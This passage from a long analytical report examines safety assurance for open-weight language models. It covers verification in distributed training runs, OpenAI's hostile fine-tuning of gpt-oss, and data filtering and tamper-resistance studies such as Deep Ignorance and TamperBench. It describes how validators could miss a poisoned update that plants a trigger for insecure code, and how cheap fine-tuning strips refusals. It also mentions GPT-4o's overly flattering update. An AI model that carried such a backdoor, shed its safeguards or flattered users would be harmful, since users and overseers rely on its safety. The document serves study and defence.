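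The workshop had a fixed term. Some members released a fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ, in late 2022, and most then moved on to other projects. Hugging Face still hosts the weights, so it comes closest to being the company responsible for the model, but hosting a model does not commit anyone to fixing it.

### Apertus and Olmo: institutions that could sign

Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) names three leads and lists the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre among the institutions involved. These institutions are permanent and can sign a document and take responsibility for it.

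Apertus's developers have already published compliance documents under the AI Act. The model has an unrestrictive licence, and its larger version took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The developers therefore needed only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. They published the summary, along with a document that follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Their advisers included a lawyer from the Swiss firm Vischer. The documents cover transparency and copyright, and neither contains a claim that Apertus is safe for a particular use.

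Developers cannot recall model weights once they are released, even if they want to, so Apertus's developers rely on users to handle requests to delete personal data. In the model's documentation, they advised users to download an output filter every six months, but the filter did not exist when the model was released.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, develops the Olmo models mostly with its own staff, so it could sign a safety claim more easily than a consortium could. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released every stage, checkpoint and data point, with the code and the training logs. (A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.)

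| Published item | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether it contains a given text, such as the questions of a test the model later passed |
| Checkpoints from each stage | At which stage a behaviour appeared |
| Training code, saved states and the order of the data | Whether they really produce the published weights |
| Evaluation code | Whether the reported scores are right |
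| Logs | Whether the run had faults that the report leaves out |

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), an outside study, uses Olmo checkpoints from successive stages of training and identifies each by its hash, a short code computed from the files. An assessor could also use hashes to tie evidence to one exact version.

The third row of the table is the most demanding check. *SwaFlow* (2026), which trains a different kind of language model on Olmo's data, comes with 386 saved training states, mostly 40 billion tokens apart, and anyone can resume training from any of them. Suppose that a model with 32 billion parameters came with states at the same spacing. Using the earlier estimate of six operations per parameter per token, rerunning one interval would take

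6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^10) ≈ 8 × 10^21 operations

That is about seven months on one AI chip at the speed assumed earlier, or roughly a day on 250 chips. A university could afford to check a few intervals picked at random, though not the whole run. The rerun would not match the published state exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. The checker would have to decide how large a difference rounding could explain, and a developer who had secretly added a little data might stay within that margin.

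### How separate computers train one model

In a data centre, the chips exchange results after every training step. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

The usual solution is to communicate less often and send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters in rounds:

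1. Every participant starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Participant *r* trains alone for 30 steps on an assigned share of the data and ends up with slightly different weights, θ_r.
3. The participant computes the difference, Δ_r = θ − θ_r. From each block of 4,096 values it sends only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits each. Most of what it leaves out carries over to the next round.
4. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them, and moves the shared weights by that average: θ_new = θ − α × average(Δ_r), where α sets the size of the move.

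Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, so the 64 values sent per block take 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at full precision would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. A round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

Other projects split the model itself, so that each computer holds only a few of its layers and passes intermediate results along. This lets people join with a single graphics card, whereas each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that eight B200s cost about $50 an hour and that "almost no one can join" on those terms.

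### Accepting updates from strangers

S-CORE relies on qualified committers to read each patch before they merge it. An update to a neural network is a list of millions of small numbers with no comments or evident purpose. Nobody can review it by reading it, so distributed projects have to judge updates by their effects.

In the Covenant-72B run, a program called a validator tested a participant's update by applying it to the model and measuring whether the model got better at predicting a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A participant whose update helped more on the other data had probably skipped the work or copied somebody, and got a negative score. The validator kept a running ranking, and at most 20 updates went into each round. The software scaled the updates so that no single one could dominate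 the average. On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round and 16.9 contributed. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

These checks should catch laziness and clumsy sabotage, but they look much weaker against a patient attacker. Suppose a participant trains honestly on the assigned data but mixes in a few examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The update still improves predictions on the assigned data, so the validator has no reason to reject it. Averaging dilutes the attack, but the attacker can repeat it every round. The benchmark scores that Lidin and colleagues report would not reveal it either, since none of the tests contains the phrase.

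Prime Intellect, an American company, reduced this problem when training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, by keeping the weight updates on a trusted cluster (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Outsiders only used the current model to write solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and the trusted cluster then trained on them. A worker might cheat by running a smaller model, so each one had to send a fingerprint of the model's internal activity with its text. A trusted validator recomputed the activity, which takes far less time than writing the text, and compared the result with the fingerprint. *TOPLOC* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

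A formula assigned the problems, so workers could not choose easy ones. A worker whose file failed a check was penalised and removed from the run. This is a much stronger defence than Covenant-72B's, because the validator can compare a worker's computation with what an honest worker's should look like. But it protects only the stage in which a model is trained by attempting problems, and INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has not published the model's training data.

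Nous Research, another American company, has been more open about the gap. In its Psyche network, a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, assigns the work, and participants chosen as witnesses confirm that the others have done theirs. To detect false results, Psyche gives two participants the same work and compares their answers. Honest answers differ a little, so the check must allow some difference. If it allows too little, honest participants fail, and if it allows too much, an attacker can shift the model slightly in every round. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls a practical implementation of verification "still an open problem".

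*DICE* (2026) usefully tests a defence when a fifth of the workers and a fifth of the validators are malicious. However, its models are tiny by current standards, and its attackers choose at random between poisoning and fraud in each round rather than studying the defence first, as a real attacker would.

### Who runs a run that nobody owns

An organisation chose the data and the design for each run, although the builders of these systems often describe them as leaderless. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says its runs have "no human intermediary", but only approved participants could join the training run for its first large model, Consilience, according to Lidin and colleagues. Covenant AI changed its model's learning rate partway through training, when fewer people took part than it had planned for.

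*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example, Pluralis-8B, which was trained with 330 contributed computers over 40 days. Contributors joined and left hundreds of times. The company, Pluralis Research, used a single service to decide who could join and check that they ran unmodified software, and could bar them by refusing to renew their credentials. Only the company's own machines held the first and last layers or did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized". Even with this control, the company had no direct way to confirm that an admitted computer was doing its assigned work.

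This central control helps with safety because it leaves a company that could sign. Pluralis wants to remove the control eventually, and to prevent any participant from extracting the complete weights. That might protect the contributors' investment, but an assessor could then examine the model only through the network, with no fixed copy to test or keep as evidence.

The records may also become hard to obtain. Covenant AI trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. In April 2026, a month after publishing the model, it left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Covenant AI's accusation that co-founder Jacob Steeves really controlled Bittensor. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied one of the specific charges. An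 assessor asking who controlled the infrastructure during training would get conflicting answers.

The participants are often anonymous. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) gives only online handles for many of the people who supplied computers. An integrator could hardly ask them for evidence of competence and could not sue them.

### How far behind the frontier

Parameter counts alone are a poor measure of training scale, which also depends on how much text is used to train the model. The table uses the same rule of six operations per parameter per token.

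| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who supplied the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 4 × 10^23 | One public supercomputer |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | One public supercomputer |
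| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | The developer, using 48 rented chips |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | Volunteers whom the company admitted |

Orion-100B has the most parameters of the internet-trained models and by far the least training. Cruz, who presents it as a test of the system, stopped the training after two days to save money. INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect announced in November 2025, does not belong in the table. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the company trained it on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from another developer's model.

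In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. It found that the compute used in distributed runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but doubted that distributed runs would catch up this decade. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI had already described. If frontier training has kept growing at its earlier rate, the gap is now several thousandfold. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to a standard model of 2023 or 2024.

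### Is a fully open model easier to assure?

Readers of a closed laboratory's safety report have to take much of it on trust. If the report gives a high score on a test of medical knowledge, for example, they cannot tell whether the test questions were in the training data. With Olmo, they can search the data, run the same test on the same weights, and see whether earlier checkpoints scored as well. This makes independent assessment more useful, because assessors do not have to rely on the developer for every fact.

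The counterargument is that nobody can tell from this material how the model will behave. A programmer who reads the code of Zephyr's queue can find the timeout that loses an alarm. A language model's training code has no line about alarms or medicines, because the model learns what to do with them from the data, and what it learns is stored in the weights. The data are public, but there is far too much to read. At 300 tokens a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reading Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 30,000 years. People can search the data quickly, but only if they already know what to look for.

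INTELLECT-2 gives some evidence for this reply. Its developers had their own code, the practice problems and results from experiments on smaller models. They wanted the model to keep its reasoning to a length set by the user. Small models had learned this fairly quickly, but the large one learned it much more slowly, and the run ended before it could do so precisely. The developers also found QwQ-32B less stable to train than another model built from the same base model, and had only a hypothesis about the cause. If they could not predict these problems, an outsider with the same files is unlikely to do better.

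The reply seems right about prediction, but open data become much more useful once somebody has found a fault. Suppose a model recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. With everything public, an investigator can find when in training the error appeared, search the data for the wrong dose, remove the passages containing it, resume training from an earlier state, and see whether the error goes away. A closed laboratory could do the same, but its customers would have to trust its account of the result.

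Cryptography may narrow the difference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol in which a developer commits to a specific checkpoint. An auditor then chooses an evaluation, and the developer proves the checkpoint's score through a method designed to keep the weights secret. This would stop a laboratory from testing one model and selling another, though the auditor still has to choose an evaluation that would expose the danger.

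Full openness therefore gives better evidence about how a model was made and a better chance of explaining its failures. Evidence of how it behaves comes from testing, which requires only the weights. Apertus and Olmo come with more evidence than most commercial models, and the institutions behind them could sign a safety argument. But neither developer has named a use, set out its hazards and argued from this evidence that the model is safe enough for it.

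## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before releasing weights

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach to the developers of Apertus and Olmo. When it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it kept the training data secret but published an argument that the release would not make catastrophic misuse much easier. To gather evidence, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could and measured the result.

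gpt-oss is a language model in two sizes. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the hostile tests used that one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put its downloads at more than 3 million a month. They contrast it with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI could still roll back in April 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* recalls that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in July 2025 that gpt-oss needed more safety tests before its release.

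### The argument for release

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the company's conclusions. Together they make an argument in four steps:

1. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so testing only the released version would miss the main danger.
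2. OpenAI therefore trained its own hostile versions, one for biology and one for hacking. Both stayed below the level that the company calls "High" capability.
3. The hostile versions added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.
4. Releasing the weights was therefore acceptable.

In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help, which they could not otherwise get, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but tested only the ordinary model for it. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from High capability in AI research and that a little extra training would not change this.

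The argument covers deliberate misuse for severe harm, not whether gpt-oss is fit for any particular job. OpenAI calls its document a model card rather than a system card because other companies will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. Without web access, the larger model answered 78% of the questions incorrectly in one test of factual knowledge. A company that wanted to put gpt-oss in a medical device would need a separate safety argument for that device.

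### How OpenAI built the hostile versions

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, the researchers then trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 puzzles from security contests and blocked websites that contained solutions. OpenAI has not released either version.

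The main yardstick was o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, which the company had placed below High. The team also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Four of the biology tests had scores from human experts:

| Test | Expert score | Hostile gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the three open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
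| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above |

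The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The hostile version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. The team also built five simulated networks in which a model had to chain several steps into a complete attack, and no model succeeded without hints.

These tests are small, so narrow gaps mean little. The last test in the table used 52 questions to compare models with experts. For a score near *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin is roughly

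1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.364 and *n* = 52, the 95% margin of error is 13 points either way. For a score of 42% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions, it is about 9 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the noise can make it hard to tell whether two models differ.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked the AI evaluation non-profit METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. In response, it added an unpublished test that the model could not have seen and training data on faulty lab protocols.

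METR (2025) described its role in the review as narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier experiment on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it make one change to its account of the review, removing a reference to an unpublished draft, but METR's conclusions stayed the same.

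SecureBio went further and tested the hostile version itself. It found the model generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable than o3.

METR's main unresolved concern was the danger threshold. OpenAI publishes expert scores for individual tests but not how many of them a model must beat to count as High. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or how it had registered them. OpenAI says it decides holistically, also considering threats and available safeguards. That may be sensible, but an assessor under IEC 61508 would expect to see the acceptance criteria before the results.

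The missing criteria matter because the biology conclusion depends heavily on lab protocols. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert score on all but one of four biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA. Hostile gpt-oss showed much the same pattern. One reviewer wanted ProtocolQA dropped from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a major gap. The claim that gpt-oss fell short of High in biology therefore rests largely on its difficulty in debugging experiments, which is reasonable if novices do get stuck there. The closed frontier had also just advanced, as OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025.

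### Was the simulated attacker strong enough?

OpenAI's test probably did capture the worst case for most attackers. OpenAI used its own training software, which few outsiders could match, and assumed a seven-figure budget. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford computing on roughly that scale.

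According to Infosecurity Magazine, Eric Wallace said the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm. But the model card describes the hacking scores as likely "lower bounds", because better tools or training could raise them substantially. The second description is more accurate, because a failed attempt to make a model dangerous shows only what that attempt could do, and another team might do better.

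Wallace and colleagues list several ways their testing may have fallen short. Their specialist data were limited and included no real, previously unknown security flaws, and their tools were simple. They also did not put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out before training, which a determined attacker might try to do.

They partly answer that last worry by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the missing half. But if OpenAI also filtered hazardous documents out of o4-mini's data, the comparison cannot show what those documents would add.

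METR worries about another gap more than OpenAI seems to have. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. A malicious user could start from that version without needing the start-up's money or data. OpenAI's instructions excluded this case from the review. Casper and colleagues add that tampering also includes merging models, editing their weights and steering their internal activity, which researchers have studied less than further training.

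### The weights stay the same while methods improve

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025, but the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy, so someone with later methods might get a more dangerous result.

The hacking result looks more vulnerable to this than the biology result. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because of general weaknesses: it misjudged time limits, mishandled tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. Better software around the model can compensate for some of these faults by tracking time or dividing a job among several copies of the model. The team tried a few such techniques, none of which raised scores by more than four points, but did not try the more elaborate systems that other researchers had found helpful.

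Repeated attempts also help an attacker. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker would probably get caught long before making that many attempts on a live network, but the team acknowledges that someone searching public source code for flaws on a private computer can try as often as their budget allows.

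An outsider who repeated the tests today could show that gpt-oss had become more capable, but not that it had crossed OpenAI's threshold, because nobody outside the company knows where the threshold is. The finding would also have limited practical importance, since an attacker in late 2026 can start from better open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best of these trail closed models by only about four months. Improved methods therefore make gpt-oss more dangerous in absolute terms, but newer models reduce its share of the total danger.

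### Does comparison with existing models let risk creep up?

The claim that gpt-oss added little is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already get. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody and deprives researchers and hospitals of a model they can run on their own machines.

In one respect, OpenAI's comparison was stricter than it had to be. The team gave gpt-oss hostile training and a web browser, but tested the three Chinese models without hostile training and mostly without browsing. With the same treatment, those models would presumably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less.

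However, the models OpenAI compared gpt-oss with changed during the work. At first the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the hostile version of gpt-oss beat by an average of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's automated tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI ran the comparison with these models itself and concluded that they had caught up. The final version of the claim therefore depends on the company's own tests and on two models that other companies had only just released.

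Small marginal risks can add up over successive releases. If the best open-weight model scores 30% on ProtocolQA and each new release adds 3 points, every developer can truthfully report a small improvement that is within the margin of error. But after eight releases the score is 54%, the experts' consensus level.

OpenAI's researchers anticipated this problem. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, to avoid a series of releases that "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels". A developer who relies only on comparison with other models has no point at which to stop. OpenAI's own argument does have a limit, because a hostile version that reached High would have failed at the second step, however little it added to what other models could already do. That is a good reply, although a published threshold would make it stronger.

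Reviewers also suggested measuring how gpt-oss might work alongside a closed model. An attacker could put most questions to the stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only for those that the closed model refuses. OpenAI declined because closed models seldom refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The tests therefore could not measure the danger, and the low refusal rate does not show that it is small, because real attack planning would involve many more questions that a closed model refuses. Nobody measured how much gpt-oss added to the danger, though it may have been little, since other open-weight models could also answer the refused questions.

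### Which other developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of the ten organisations whose 2025 language models had the most downloads by mid-October that year. The sample included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Z.AI.

| Safety measure | Developers reporting it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (OpenAI) |
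| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies traceable | 0 |

They knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that companies may have run such tests without reporting them. But an integrator or regulator cannot use a test that nobody has described. OpenAI was also comparing gpt-oss with models whose worst-case results nobody had published.

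The survey stops in October 2025, so it omits many newer models. OpenAI followed gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that companies can use to classify content under their own safety rules (heise online, *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*). The company has since focused on closed models.

The most likely exception is Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found its model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". The company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing them. Two weeks later it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, promising "robust safety testing" and staged releases in the abstract. The abstract does not specify whether the testing included hostile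 training, so Inkling is only a possible second case.

Among the Chinese laboratories, Z.AI has moved furthest towards OpenAI's approach, at least on paper. The report on its GLM-4.5 model, which was in the survey, mentioned none of the five measures. For GLM-5.3, in August 2026, the company first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights last. In November it issued guidance with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Their description of GLM-5.3's release mentions safety evaluations but not tests of this kind.

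To address the ratchet, Tse and colleagues also want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and to review regularly whether a run of individually acceptable releases has changed the total risk. But they would require only light checks for releases "well below the frontier" set by the best closed models. As that frontier rises, more capable models qualify for light checks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its "Critical" level for hacking, one step above High. Such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model well below Astra could therefore get only light checks even if it were above High.

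If open-weight models are about four months behind, one with Astra's abilities could appear in early 2027. The four-month estimate comes from general benchmarks, and the gap in hacking may be wider. OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss implies that nobody should release the weights of such a model, even if it adds very little to what existing open-weight models can do. But if one laboratory releases one anyway, without testing it, the next laboratory with a similar model will be able to report accurately that its own adds almost nothing.

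## Deep Ignorance and TamperBench: safeguards meant to survive modification

OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove gpt-oss's refusals, and argued that they would gain little from doing so. A developer could make a stronger claim if a safeguard still worked after someone changed the weights, which researchers call tamper resistance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to make models tamper-resistant by keeping dangerous material out of their training data. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the refusals of 21 open-weight models were tamper-resistant.

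### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then use far less training to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that this later training doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge. An attacker can therefore make the model share it by undoing the refusal training, without having to teach the model any virology.

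Weakening a model's refusals is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that did it with ten examples and less than $0.20 of training. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models are vulnerable too, but their developers can monitor the service or shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a cost of under $200 for the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B. Even harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals, so a company may remove them by accident.

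"Unlearning" methods try to erase the knowledge itself from a finished model. Their developers often report resistance to thousands of hostile examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack these methods, even the best survive only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after processing a batch of text. The knowledge comes back so quickly that the methods seem mostly to have hidden it.

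If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to find suitable texts and teach it from scratch, which should take longer.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered the data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew little about topics related to biological weapons. They filtered its training data in three stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology.
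2. A simple search looked for these terms in every training document. More than 90% of the documents passed at once because they contained too few of them.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and separated the dangerous topics from ordinary biology.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

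The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8% to 9% of the total. A weaker version used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed about 5%.

For comparison, the team trained an identical model on unfiltered data. To protect trained models, it also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text, and a strengthened version of it.

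Deep Ignorance tested its models with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than the circuit-broken ones, so they retained some knowledge or some skill at guessing.

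Filtering caused no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

### What the filtered models withstood

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the documents it had used to build the word list. Each run went through the documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models knowledge of the missing topics.

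This is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, at least for factual knowledge. Filtering doesn't seem to work for tendencies such as abusive language, probably because a model doesn't need specialist facts to be abusive. It also may not work well for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on how the data is filtered, since OpenAI's partial filtering of the training data for gpt-oss had little effect on the model's biology scores.

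The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one scored above 50% on the standard biology test, and did not turn them into chatbots. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that the filter let through.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model whose training data was filtered to remove a subject can still use information about that subject in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asked with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included.

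Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how the model processes dangerous text, whatever the text's source. A model with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the passage. But when the team fine-tuned the models before supplying the passage, none of the defences worked.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a model that searches the web by itself, compares a hundred papers and explains them to a novice. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test, in large models, of how much worse a model without the relevant knowledge does such work than a model with it. Until someone runs one, a developer who filters the training data can claim that the model lacks certain knowledge, but not that it cannot help someone who looks that knowledge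 up.

### TamperBench: every refusal gave way

Hossain and colleagues studied refusals rather than filtering. They studied 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

TamperBench tested models against nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six were hostile fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran. For each combination of model and attack, software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, as a persistent attacker would.

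The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how fully and convincingly the model answers dangerous requests. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. This condition is sensible because the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on that test. A model that badly damaged may agree to every request without giving useful answers.

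All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. The team also applied seven published defences to three 8-billion-parameter models.

| Defence | Harm score after hostile tampering | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, as released by its developers | Worst case fell from 0.88 to 0.76 | Fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack |
| CRL, as released by its developers | Worst case 0.87, against 0.88 without it | Almost none |
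| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, applied by the team | Average within 0.04 of the undefended model on two of the three models | Varied |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine, applied by the team | Average still at least 0.70 | On Llama, fell to 0.07–0.09, about what guessing would score |

None of these safeguards survived modification. TAR did best, but it more than halved the model's general score, so a developer would be unlikely to release the resulting model.

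The team then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After some tuning, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster might therefore protect a company that fine-tunes on slightly contaminated data. Against the full attack, both tuned defences still let the score reach at least 0.82.

Larger models were not more resistant to tampering either. In smaller trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller version.

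The filtered models from Deep Ignorance have not gone through these tests, so nobody knows how well they would resist an attacker who tries 40 settings of each method.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Several studies in 2026 suggest that it does, in one sense. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on documents from which they had removed individual medical words and phrases. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. In both cases the gap grew with model size.

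*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers trained models to store each sensitive subject in its own small module, so that a developer could, for example, delete the virology module before releasing the weights but keep it for trusted users. The remaining model resisted hostile training about as well as one trained on filtered data. However, the attack used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a larger one to recover some of the deleted knowledge.

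In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second measure. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they made the model slightly worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. After filtering alone, an attacker needed 0.10 million tokens to bring a 1-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one on medical text. Adding the second measure raised this about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about twenty books of text.

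The same experiment gives reason to doubt that size alone will protect filtered models. Across a ninefold increase in model size, the number of tokens needed to undo plain filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. Larger filtered models start further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but they also learn faster.

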